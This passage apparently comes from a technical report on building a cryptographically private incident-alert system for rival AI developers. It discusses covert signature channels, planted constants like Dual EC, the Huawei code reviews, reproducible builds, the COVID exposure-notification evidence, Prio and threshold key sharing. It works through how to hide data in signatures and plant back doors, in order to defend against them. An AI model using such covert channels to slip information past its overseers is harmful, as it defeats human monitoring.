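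Digital signatures can carry much more, because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer can replace that number with a message. Suppose E's software signs its count of 4 with the signing key 3, using arithmetic modulo 23, and wants to hide the number 7:

1. It calculates 5⁷, which is 17 modulo 23. This is the first half of the signature.
2. It finds the number y for which 3 × 17 + 7 × y equals 4 modulo 22. The answer, 9, is the second half.
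3. Anyone can check the signature (17, 9) with E's public key, and it is valid.
4. Someone who knows the signing key subtracts 3 × 17 from 4 and divides by 9, modulo 22. The result is 7.

To everyone else, 7 is a random number that they never see. If a hostile government had supplied E's software and knew its signing key, every signed count could carry part of E's private records to that government.

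Simmons had found the problem in the 1970s, in a plan for counting American missiles. According to *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (Schmeh, 2018), the United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites, and a sealed unit at each site would report whether a missile was there. A Soviet-built module would add a checksum to each report, and Simmons realised that the checksum could reveal the location. Schmeh could not work out exactly how, and a reader of his blog doubted that the treaty limited the missiles in the story.

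A signature scheme can close this channel by using a fixed rule to calculate the "random" number from the message and the key. E can then sign the same count with two programs from different authors and check that the signatures are identical.

### Agreeing on the specification

The audit begins with the specification that programmers will work from. The trusted party's six instructions define what to compute, but the specification must also define the length, order and contents of every message, and what a server does when a reply is late.

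A hostile author would try to leave exploitable gaps in the document. An optional "diagnostic" field could carry C's count out of the system. A rule that restarts failed runs could let someone ask the same question twice with different inputs. If two teams write programs from the document separately, gaps like these are likely to show up as differences in how the programs behave.

### Choosing algorithms and parameters

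The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to others. The rigged machines' output looked random, but it repeated patterns often enough for American codebreakers to read the messages. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never became customers.

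Most buyers could not have outside experts test their machines' algorithms, because the designs were secret. Rival blocs should therefore accept only published algorithms that their own cryptographers have tried to break.

Even a published algorithm can contain a planted number. In 2006, the American standards institute NIST approved Dual EC, a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA). It used two constants whose origin nobody had properly explained. A toy version with the constants 2 and 8, modulo 23, shows the danger.

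Suppose the generator's secret number is 4. It publishes 2⁴, which is 16, and keeps 8⁴, which is 2, as its next secret. The constants look unrelated, but 8 is 2³. Anyone who knows this can cube the published 16 to get the new secret, 2, and predict that the next output will be 2², or 4.

In 2007, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST, could have kept a secret way to predict its output. They could not show that anyone had done so. NIST withdrew its support only after Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 suggesting that the weakness was deliberate.

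An unexplained constant is therefore reason enough to reject an algorithm. If the alert needs a constant, each bloc can commit to a random number before either reveals its own. They can then hash the two numbers together to produce the constant, so that neither bloc can steer the constant towards a value with a known shortcut.

The blocs may also distrust each other's national encryption standards. They could encrypt every message with both AES, the American standard cipher, and SM4, the Chinese one, using separate keys, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

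### Reviewing the source code

The longest public test of source review between parties that distrust each other took place in Banbury, England. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened there in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its roughly 40 staff needed a high British security clearance, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised the technical work.

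The HCSEC Oversight Board, made up of officials, network operators and Huawei executives, reported on the results every year. Its confidence fell as the reviewers learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board considered the risks to national security sufficiently mitigated, but for 2017–18 it could give "only limited assurance".

The HCSEC Oversight Board said in its report on the centre's work in 2018 that reviewers had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues that year. One release of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

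The reviewers also found lines that redefined a safe function for copying memory as an unsafe one, so the main program appeared to call the safe function but ran the unsafe one. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". A hostile author could hide a back door the same way, so reviewers have to check what code each function name runs.

The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) went further and said the report confirmed that its equipment had no back doors. The review could not establish that, because reviewers who find a dangerous line of code can rarely prove why someone wrote it. A careful saboteur would make a deliberate flaw look accidental, and an intruder can use an accidental flaw just as easily as a deliberate one.

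They may also have reasons to keep a discovery secret. The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* discloses that it could delay giving Huawei the details if a flaw was of national significance, and that this happened in 2019. The British had good reason to delay, because they needed time to protect their networks, but in a program shared by rivals, a government that found a flaw might keep it for spying. If both blocs review the code, at least neither can count on being the only one to know about a flaw.

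### Matching the running program to the source

Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. A hostile author could give reviewers clean source code and install machine code that doesn't match it.

HCSEC first tried in 2011 to match Huawei's source code to the programs running in British networks, but failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the source. Huawei appears to have provided all of it since 2017, but its build process was so disorderly that the board still could not be confident that the reviewed source had produced those programs. Some build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some compilers could produce different output from the same source. By the end of 2019, HCSEC had verified eight builds, each through a special effort rather than as a routine result of Huawei's process.

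A reproducible build avoids this problem. The specification fixes the compiler, its settings, the order of the files and anything else that could affect the output, such as the date. Each bloc then compiles the source on its own computers. If the two results have the same hash, neither bloc has added anything to the program during compilation. If the software runs in an enclave, the developers compare this hash with the chip's attestation.

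The compiler itself could still be compromised. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into a login program and copies the malicious code into every new version of itself. In a test David A. Wheeler later developed, the auditor builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the resulting compiler with the suspect one. A difference would reveal the malicious code unless both compilers contained it.

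### Checking the random numbers

Secret shares protect C's count only if nobody can predict them. C split its count of 5 into 90, 33 and 84, choosing the first two at random. If the author of C's software can predict 90 and 33 and also controls server 3, which holds 84, the author can add the three shares and recover the 5.

Statistical tests won't reveal whether the software's author can predict its random numbers. An author can generate numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key that only the author knows, and the output will pass every ordinary test of randomness. Auditors therefore have to trace where the numbers come from.

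A back door built for one government's use can also serve anyone else who manages to alter it. Juniper Networks used the random-number generator Dual EC in its firewalls, with a constant of its own, and designed the software to pass the output through a second, safer generator. A programming error skipped that step. In 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's constant with another, which would have let them decrypt traffic. Juniper did not disclose the unauthorised code until 2015.

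The best defence is for each developer to combine random numbers from several independent sources, such as devices from different makers. Adding the numbers modulo 101 gives an unpredictable result as long as at least one source is good and the others cannot react to its output.

### Controlling updates

A hostile author could submit a clean program for the first audit and add a flaw later. In 2019, Huawei repaired serious vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment, but the repair also added a command that switched off protective checks. The board attributed this to poor security awareness, but the change would have been just as dangerous if someone had made it on purpose.

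Auditing takes more work when the software exists in several versions. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had to examine each. For the alert, both blocs should sign the hash of every release, and their servers should refuse any release without both signatures. Publishing the hashes would also make it harder for a supplier to give one customer a weaker version, as Crypto AG did.

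This lets either bloc veto a fix, perhaps to keep exploiting the flaw. The rules should therefore suspend the alert when a serious flaw is known and the blocs cannot agree on a fix.

Trade policy can also weaken the assurance an audit provides. American sanctions led Huawei to replace components in its products, and the NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance for some of those products. In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* reports that Huawei made steady progress on known problems during 2020, but no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

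### Separate programs or one shared program

In multiparty computation, each bloc can run software written by its own engineers on its own chips. The protocol's security definition allows for the other side running any software, so neither bloc has to inspect the other's server. They only need to agree on the specification, algorithms and parameters. Each bloc still has to audit its own code, but nobody involved should want to hide a flaw.

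With an enclave, both blocs send secrets to one program on one chip, so they must agree on every line of source code, the compiler, every update and the hardware. This is a strong reason to use multiparty computation wherever it is fast enough, as it is for the weekly count. The developers should also avoid using a rival's software to split their counts into shares, because that program has access to the unsplit count.

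Independent implementations also help catch mistakes. The blocs can run both programs on the same million test inputs and investigate any difference in the outputs. However, separate teams often make the same errors. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

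Formal verification can rule out whole classes of errors. Programmers state precisely what a program should do and write a mathematical proof that it does so for every input. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. Each bloc can run a checker it trusts, even if it distrusts the author of the proof.

The weak point is the theorem that the author proves. A proof that the program answers "alert" exactly when the total is at least 12 does not rule out that the program also writes the five counts to a file. The proof may also not cover timing, which can leak secrets. A hostile author would therefore try to leave something out of the theorem, which is short enough for people on both sides to read closely.

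Verifying software used to take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took some 20 person-years in the 2000s.

### What AI has changed

By 2026, AI could do much of the work of finding flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company had it examine, including several major cryptographic libraries. A team the size of HCSEC's could now examine far more code. But the same tools help attackers. The bloc with the better model might find flaws in a shared program that the other bloc misses, which is another reason to use separate programs.

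AI also makes formal proofs easier to write, though people still have to check what they prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, points out that a machine-checked proof depends heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often takes experts to judge. Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Mythos took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

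The attack applies to a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling, whereas the full version has at least 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still far from practical, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

Mythos did more damage to HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours of work, and for roughly $100,000, it found an attack that halves the effective key length. The expected work to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not affect other schemes, but it suggests that a few years of human review are no longer enough to trust a new design.

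Late in 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. One describes new quantum attacks on two of those standards already in use, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attacks pose no immediate threat. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

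Days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found other cryptographic weaknesses, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). The companies did not name the algorithms but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Chrome will also stop trusting certain keys based on P-256, a common elliptic curve, in March 2027. It would be sensible to treat older public-key methods as doubtful until the companies publish more.

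### Which assumptions the alert depends on

The methods for the alert depend on different mathematical problems, so a single discovery would not break them all.

| Part of the system | What must hold | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shares | Unpredictable random numbers, and too few colluding servers | No mathematical discovery can break them |
| Garbled circuits | A strong symmetric cipher, and secure oblivious transfer | Oblivious transfer usually needs public-key methods |
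| Diffie-Hellman intersection | The difficulty of finding a secret exponent | Quantum computers, and possibly the undisclosed weaknesses |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually the difficulty of lattice problems | Younger mathematics, now under heavy study by AI |
| Enclave attestation | Secure signatures and an honest, undamaged chip | Today's chips mostly sign with elliptic curves |

C still has to send the secret shares to the servers. If C uses public-key encryption, a government could record the messages, break the encryption years later and add up the shares. Signatures are less vulnerable to such a delayed attack, because a forger must break them while someone still relies on them.

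Symmetric ciphers such as AES are the safer choice for sending the shares. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes them as deliberately messy and hard to untangle, whereas public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit. With five developers and one server in each bloc, couriers could deliver ten secret keys, one for each developer-server pair, and an eleventh for the link between the servers. The servers would still need oblivious transfer to prepare their triples. They should use a post-quantum version of it and be ready to replace that version.

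## COVID-19 exposure notification as a test of private alerts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, tens of millions of people carried a private alert system on their phones. Apple and Google released it in May 2020 as Exposure Notifications. It warned people who had spent time near someone who later tested positive, without giving any government or company a list of who had met whom. By early 2021, the United States and 36 other countries used it, according to Stateline's *For States’ Covid Contact Tracing Apps, Privacy Tops Utility*. Researchers have since tried to measure how many infections it prevented, so there is evidence on both whether the technology works and how people respond to a private alert.

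### How a phone warned its owner

Suppose Alice and Bob sit near each other on a train, and both have switched the system on. Schiefelbein, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Contact Tracing Assessment*, describe what happens next:

1. Every day, each phone creates a new secret key and uses it to generate a series of random-looking codes. It broadcasts one code by Bluetooth and changes to the next about every 15 minutes.
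2. Bob's phone stores the codes it receives from Alice's phone for up to 14 days, with the time and the strength of the signal.
3. Alice tests positive. The health department sends a one-time upload code to the phone number on her test record.
4. If Alice enters the upload code, a server checks it, and her phone uploads its daily keys for the past 14 days.
5. Every phone downloads newly uploaded keys several times a day. Bob's phone uses Alice's keys to regenerate her rotating codes and finds some of them in its own log.
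6. Bob's phone calculates a risk score from the signal strength, the length of the contact and how infectious Alice probably was that day. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the health authority, Bob sees an alert with advice.

The server holds the keys of people who tested positive, but Bob's phone does the matching, so whoever runs the server never learns that Alice met Bob. The alert doesn't name Alice, though Bob could guess if he had met only one person that day.

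Exposure notification is much simpler than private set intersection, although both find common entries. Alice's phone can publish its keys because they are random, whereas anyone can guess an internet address by trying them all. The two phones share a code only because one broadcast it to the other. An attacker who targets both C and D leaves no shared random code with them, so the developers would still need private set intersection to compare their indicators.

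### Evidence from England and Wales

The NHS COVID-19 app, which used the Apple and Google system, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied its first three months and estimated that about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. About 560,000 users tested positive, and 72% of them agreed to warn their contacts, which produced roughly 1.7 million notifications.

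The number of users may have been lower. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports missing and duplicated records in the early usage data. The count settled at around 13.5 million after an update in December 2020.

Of the people who received a notification, 6.0% reported a positive test during their quarantine or the two weeks after it, with a plausible range of 5 to 7%. The rate was similar, at 6.9%, among close contacts found by human tracers. The app also reached more people, with 4.4 contacts for each consenting case compared with 1.8 for the tracers.

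#### Two ways to count cases that never happened

Wymant and colleagues first used a model to estimate how many cases the alerts averted. An invented example shows the method. If 1,000 people get an alert, about 60 are infected. Suppose each would infect one other person, and half of those infections would happen after the alert. If quarantine prevents 61% of these, the alerts directly prevent about 18 infections. Each of those infections would have led to others. If the average chain were ten cases long, the 1,000 alerts would avert about 180 cases.

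With real data, the model gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000), or about 167 per 1,000 notifications. The 61% figure for quarantine adherence was a compromise between surveys that disagreed widely. In one, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while others found that more than 80% did.

The second method compared neighbouring local authorities to see whether places with more app users had fewer cases. App users were more common in rural and richer areas, which might have had fewer cases anyway. Areas where many people later used the app already had different case numbers before its launch. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared only neighbours with similar earlier case numbers, which removed the correlation between app use and pre-launch cases. This method gave an estimated 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000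 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

The first estimate is too low if the app made people keep their distance before they got an alert, and the second is too high if app users were more careful in ways the comparison did not account for. Wymant and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between the two.

An unplanned experiment provides better evidence that the app itself made a difference. On 29 October 2020, an update lowered the risk threshold, and each case then led to 2.9 times as many notifications. The estimated effect on infections rose by a similar factor, 2.4 to 2.8.

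Kendall and colleagues estimated that about 7 million notifications in the app's first year averted around 1 million cases, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million, and about 9,600 deaths. They adapted the earlier model, so the result again depends on how people behaved after an alert. *Impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales*, an account by one of the researchers, calls the route from alert to reported test a "leaky pipeline" because some people delete the app, some never take a test, and some test positive without reporting it.

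### Washington State and its surveys

Washington State launched its version, WA Notify, on 30 November 2020. The state Department of Health's *Innovation and Partnership* (2023) reports that more than 225,000 people had used it to warn others by early 2023, and cites an estimate of 5,500 cases averted in the first four months. University of Washington researchers later estimated that it averted 64,000 cases in the year from March 2021. In their model, the alerts directly prevented about 8,700 of these infections, and the rest were further infections that the researchers assumed would have followed.

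| Place and period | Method | Cases averted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, first three months | Model | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 |
| England and Wales, first three months | Comparison of neighbouring areas | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |
| England and Wales, first year | Model | About 1 million | 450,000 to 1.4 million |
| Washington, first four months | Model | 5,500 | 2,800 to 8,200 |
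| Washington, March 2021 to February 2022 | Model | 64,000 | 35,000 to 92,000 |

Washington also asked people what they did after an alert. *Engagement in Protective Behaviors by Digital Exposure Notification Users* (2022) describes two surveys from the first half of 2021. In the first, 40% of 1,507 respondents said they intended to take a test, and 67% planned to watch for symptoms. In the follow-up, 57.5% of 407 respondents said they had taken a test, and 84% said they had watched for symptoms.

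These figures probably overstate the response. People who ignored the alert were unlikely to fill in a survey about it, and only about a quarter as many people answered the second survey as the first. The answers were also self-reported. The figures don't show that people did more than they had intended, because the most conscientious may have been more likely to answer both surveys.

The surveys give stronger evidence on speed. About 84% of the first group got the alert before a human tracer reached them, and 42.5% of the second group never heard from a tracer.

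*Use of Digital COVID-19 Exposure Notifications at a Large Gathering* reports a smaller survey, conducted after a possible exposure at a Washington public health conference in 2022. Of the 464 registered attendees, 205 responded, and 74% of the 201 included in the analysis had WA Notify switched on. People who work in public health are not typical users, so this figure is a poor guide to use among the general population.

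### Too private to evaluate

Researchers had to rely on surveys and models because the system gave health departments so little information. Stateline reported in early 2021 that about 2 million phones in Virginia were enrolled in the state's system, which had sent almost 26,000 notifications. But officials could not see where the exposures had happened or whether anyone had stayed home afterwards. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said the designers had "sacrificed the ability to effectively measure if it worked." He thought the money would have been better spent on testing and human tracers.

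Schiefelbein and colleagues, who advised American health departments on the system, also could not measure its overall performance because of its privacy design. They instead tested parts of it with phones in the pockets of mannequins.

#### How Prio adds up private reports

Apple and Google responded with a second system, described in their paper *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021). ENPA collected statistics from phones whose owners opted in, such as how many had shown an alert. It used Prio, a form of multiparty computation that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017.

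Each phone turns its statistics into a list of entries, 0 for no or 1 for yes. It randomly flips about one entry in 3,000, then splits every entry into two secret shares and encrypts one share for each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and combining the two sums gives the total.

A dishonest phone could distort the total by entering 50 instead of 1, and neither server would notice from its share alone. Prio therefore makes the phone prove that each entry x is 0 or 1, the only numbers for which x × (x − 1) is zero. A simplified proof for x = 1 has three steps:

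1. The phone chooses a straight line f that has the value x at position 1, and a line g that has the value x − 1 there. It picks their values at position 0 at random, say 7 and 4, so f(t) = 7 − 6t and g(t) = 4 − 4t.
2. It multiplies the two lines to get a curve, h, and sends each server shares of all three. The format fixes h at zero at position 1.
3. The servers choose a random position, say 5, combine their shares of the three values there, and check that f × g = h. Here −23 × −16 = 368, which matches h.

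If the entry were 50, the product at position 1 would be 50 × 49, or 2,450, but the format allows only zero there. The phone would have to send a false curve, which could match the true product at no more than two positions. Real systems have so many positions that the servers would almost certainly choose a different one. The check doesn't reveal x, because the random values at position 0 mask both lines.

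The weekly alert needs a similar check. Its arithmetic wraps around, so with a modulus of 1,009, entering 959 has the same effect as entering −50. One developer could use this to cancel everyone else's incidents. If each developer entered its count as seven binary digits and proved that each digit was 0 or 1, the count would have to lie between 0 and 127. A further comparison could enforce the agreed maximum of 100, but neither check would detect a developer that falsely reported 0.

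#### Who ran the servers

Apple and Google each received the encrypted reports from their own phones, checked that they came from genuine devices, and removed details such as internet addresses. They then passed the shares to the two servers that added them. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, ran one server, and the National Cancer Institute, part of the US government, ran the other. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combined the two sums and showed the results to the health authorities. The reports stayed secret as long as ISRG and the institute did not collude.

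In Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, an ISRG engineer calls it one of the largest uses of multiparty computation to date and describes what made it hard to run. The cryptography itself caused less trouble than getting five organisations to work together:

- **Keys:** The phones needed the two servers' encryption keys, but the ordinary system of website certificates was unsuitable for distributing them. Apple had to issue special certificates.
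- **Separate clouds:** The servers ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds so that no single cloud company held both sets of shares. For one cloud to open files in the other, a program had to exchange credentials four times, and a mistake in the set-up could have undermined the secrecy.
- **Testing:** Corrupted intermediate results look just like valid ones. A full test took two phones and three servers belonging to at least three organisations, which had no common release process or even a shared calendar.

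Rival governments would find this coordination even harder. Geoghegan recommends a common specification with standard test data, so that each organisation can find most errors on its own before a joint test.

#### What the statistics changed

In November 2020, experts recommended two standard settings for the risk score, a cautious one that sent fewer alerts and a broader one that sent more. When they met again in August 2021, ENPA data showed that the cautious setting produced far too few alerts to be effective, so they revised it.

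Washington used ENPA and other totals to build eight performance measures, which *Trading-off privacy and utility* (2022) groups under reach, engagement and effectiveness. The paper also lists obstacles that better cryptography would not remove, including a shortage of data science skills in public health and poor links to existing health systems. Schiefelbein and colleagues found in late 2022 that states had still published little of their data.

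Calo's complaint was therefore largely right about the first months, but less so later. With ENPA, health departments could get useful totals without identifying anyone. But ENPA could not measure whether people stayed at home after an alert, so even the later estimates have wide ranges.

### What people still had to do

Phones did the matching, but health departments had to confirm infections and issue the codes people needed to report them. Without these codes, anyone could have falsely reported an infection and sent alerts to everyone they had been near. Washington State automatically sent codes to people whose positive results arrived from laboratories, and its case investigators could also issue them during interviews.

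This check became weaker as home tests spread. From December 2021, users in Washington could request a code after a positive home test, and by early 2023 about 60% of the codes used came from these requests. The state accepted less certainty because many infections would otherwise have gone unreported.

Issuing a code did not guarantee that anyone would use it. In Wyoming, about 7,000 people used the app at its peak, but only about 75 ever entered a code. Schiefelbein and colleagues found that some text messages never arrived and some links expired too soon, particularly when a state sent its daily batch of messages. In Washington, daily code use rose by 92% in the month after the state changed how its text messages appeared on phones.

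Officials also had to decide how much contact justified an alert. The first American recommendations set the threshold at 15 weighted minutes. If a minute at close range counts fully and a minute farther away counts half, ten close minutes and twelve distant ones add up to 16, enough for an alert. The right threshold depends on how infectious the current variant is, how many people are vaccinated, and how many unnecessary quarantines a government will accept, so no cryptographic method can determine it.

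An alert was useful only if it came with advice on what to do, and the right advice kept changing. In England and Wales, contacts without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test until spring 2021, so at first the app's only advice to them was to isolate. From August 2021, its advice to some people, mainly those who were vaccinated, was to take a test instead.

Health departments also needed staff to answer questions. One American state rehearsed calls from worried users before launching its system. Schiefelbein and colleagues tested that system late at night in an isolated building to avoid alerting strangers.

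Too many alerts could also lead people to switch off contact tracing. As restrictions ended in the summer of 2021, the app sent so many notifications that British newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues think the alerts and the bad publicity may have caused the drop.

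### How far the example applies to rival developers

The app could work well even though most people didn't use it, because each additional user made it slightly more effective. With only five developers, a single absence can prevent an alert. Without C, for example, this week's alert would not go off.

The large number of users also protected their privacy. A total from 100,000 phones reveals almost nothing about any one of them, even though flipping one entry in 3,000 hides very little about a single phone. The flips typically shift that total by only about 6. A group of five developers is too small to get the same protection.

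A laboratory test is also much easier to accept than an incident report. The laboratory has no stake in whether Alice is infected, and doctors broadly agree on what a positive result means. An AI developer investigates its own incidents and may disagree with others about what counts as one. A government agency could take the health department's role and confirm each incident before the developer adds it to its count. That would make it harder to invent incidents, but the rival bloc would have to trust the agency, and a developer could still conceal a real incident.

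The greatest difference is that a developer has much stronger reasons to hide an incident than an app user had to hide a positive test, and its government may order it to do so. Users could warn others anonymously and with almost no effort or risk, yet 28% of those who tested positive in the first three months did not agree to. Kendall and colleagues estimated that only 40 to 55% agreed over the first year. No hostile state was trying to make the COVID-19 alerts fail, so their success is no evidence that a private alert would survive such an attempt.

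The experience with thresholds and advice applies more directly. British officials could lower the threshold with a software update, whereas changing the weekly alert would need both blocs' consent. The developers should therefore set dates for reviewing the threshold of 12 and agree beforehand what each of them will do in the first hours after an alert. They should also record what they did, so they don't have to work it out later from surveys.

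## Opening sealed incident data in an emergency

The five developers learn from an alert that something is wrong, but not what to do about it. E may need the technical record of C's incidents within hours to check its own systems, but C may be cut off, overwhelmed or unwilling to send it. The developers can prepare by encrypting every full incident record and dividing the key among several holders. The record then stays sealed until enough holders agree to open it.

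### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to divide a key. It uses the same kind of curve as the Canadian test of private set intersection, but the starting height is the secret instead of zero.

Suppose the key to one of C's records is 7. C picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial 7 + 3x + 2x², with all arithmetic modulo 23. Each holder gets the polynomial's value when x is that holder's number.

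| Holder | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (modulo 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 34 | 11 |
| 4 | 51 | 5 |
| 5 | 72 | 3 |

Any three holders can recover the key. Holders 1, 3 and 4 double the first share, subtract twice the second and add the third:

2 × 12 − 2 × 11 + 5 = 7

Holders 1, 2 and 3 use the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 and get −16, which is also 7 modulo 23. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

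Two holders together still learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 3, for example, can work out only that it is 2 plus holder 4's share, which could be any number from 0 to 22.

The holders can also renew their shares without changing the key. If they add the values of a random curve that starts at zero, such as 4x + x², the shares become 17, 10, 9, 14 and 2, and the key is still 7. A thief who stole one old share last year and steals two new ones today can't combine them. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares.

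### Decrypting without assembling the key

With Shamir's scheme, someone has to reassemble the key and can then open everything encrypted under it. In threshold decryption, each holder instead applies its share of the key to the encrypted message, and the holders combine only the results.

The five shares above also work for this. Modulo 47, the powers of 2 repeat every 23 steps, so exponents follow arithmetic modulo 23. The public key is 2⁷, which is 34 modulo 47. Suppose C has encrypted a record with a file key, 18, and wants to seal that file key:

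1. C picks a random number, 3. It calculates 2³, which is 8, and 34³, which is 12.
2. C multiplies 18 by 12 to get 28 modulo 47, and stores the pair 8 and 28.
3. Holders 1, 3 and 4 raise 8 to the power of their own shares, 12, 11 and 5. They get 14, 37 and 9.
4. Anyone can combine these results with the earlier multipliers, now used as exponents. The answer, 14² × 9 ÷ 37², is 12.
5. Dividing 28 by 12 modulo 47 gives 18, the file key.

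The number 7 never appears in these steps, and the three results cannot be used to open any other record. A real system also requires each holder to prove that it used its true share, because one false result would make the answer wrong.

The holders can create the key without anyone knowing it. Each picks a secret number, splits it among all five using Shamir's scheme, and then adds up the shares it receives. The key is the sum of the five secret numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

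### Seals that must last for years

A description of how someone defeated a safeguard may stay dangerous for years, long enough for a government to copy the encrypted record and break the encryption later. In *Feds* (2026), Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The undisclosed weaknesses that AI models found in late 2026 add to this risk, although the NSA and two other American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred about the affected methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer, and Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that one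 of these curves, P-256, is broken. No official source has confirmed either account.

Many threshold systems use elliptic curves, and all systems like the example above fail if someone can find the secret exponent. Lattice encryption also has threshold versions, but a simpler method works for incident records. C can encrypt each record with a symmetric cipher such as AES, under a key used for nothing else, and split that key by Shamir's scheme. The security of the splitting depends on no mathematical assumption, and C can send the shares encrypted with the secret keys that couriers have already delivered.

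Somebody must then assemble the key, but this matters much less when the key opens only the one record the holders have agreed to open. The shares also take up little storage. If the developers had 14 incidents every week and divided each record into four parts with separate keys, each holder would store less than 100 kilobytes of shares a year.

### How many holders to require

If each of five holders is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least three is

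10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The same calculation works for corruption. Suppose each holder has a one in ten chance of being corrupt, meaning it would secretly give away its share.

| Holders needed | Chance of reaching enough holders | Chance that corrupt holders can open a record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
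| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five holders to take part looks like the best compromise. If all five had to take part, they would fail to open a record in 40% of emergencies.

However, both columns assume that the holders act independently. If the developers are themselves the holders, A, B and C answer to one government, and those three are enough to open a record. If there is a one in ten chance that this government orders them to open one secretly, the risk is at least 10%, not 0.86%. The figures for reaching holders are also too optimistic, because a government that cuts off D will probably cut off E too.

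Requiring four holders stops either bloc from opening a record alone, but it protects the two blocs unequally. A, B and C need only one share from the other bloc, while D and E need two. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of D and E is corrupt is 19%, while the chance that at least two of A, B and C are corrupt is 2.8%.

A fairer arrangement gives each bloc half of the key. If the key is 7, for example, the first bloc could get 20 and the second 10, which add up to 7 modulo 23. Each bloc appoints three holders and splits its half among them so that any two can recover it. If both governments want to open a record, they reach enough holders 94.5% of the time. Each bloc has the same 2.8% risk that the other could obtain its half.

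Either government could still prevent an opening by telling its holders to refuse. This is unavoidable with only two blocs, because if neither can open the records alone, each can block the other. Sealed records therefore can't force an unwilling state to disclose anything. They are useful when C can't respond, or when both governments want the data quickly and have already settled the terms.

### The election that cryptographers could not count

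In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional society for cryptographers, held an election that showed the risk of making every key holder essential. Online voting for three directors and four officers ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). The election used Helios, a system that encrypts the votes and needs trustees to decrypt the result.

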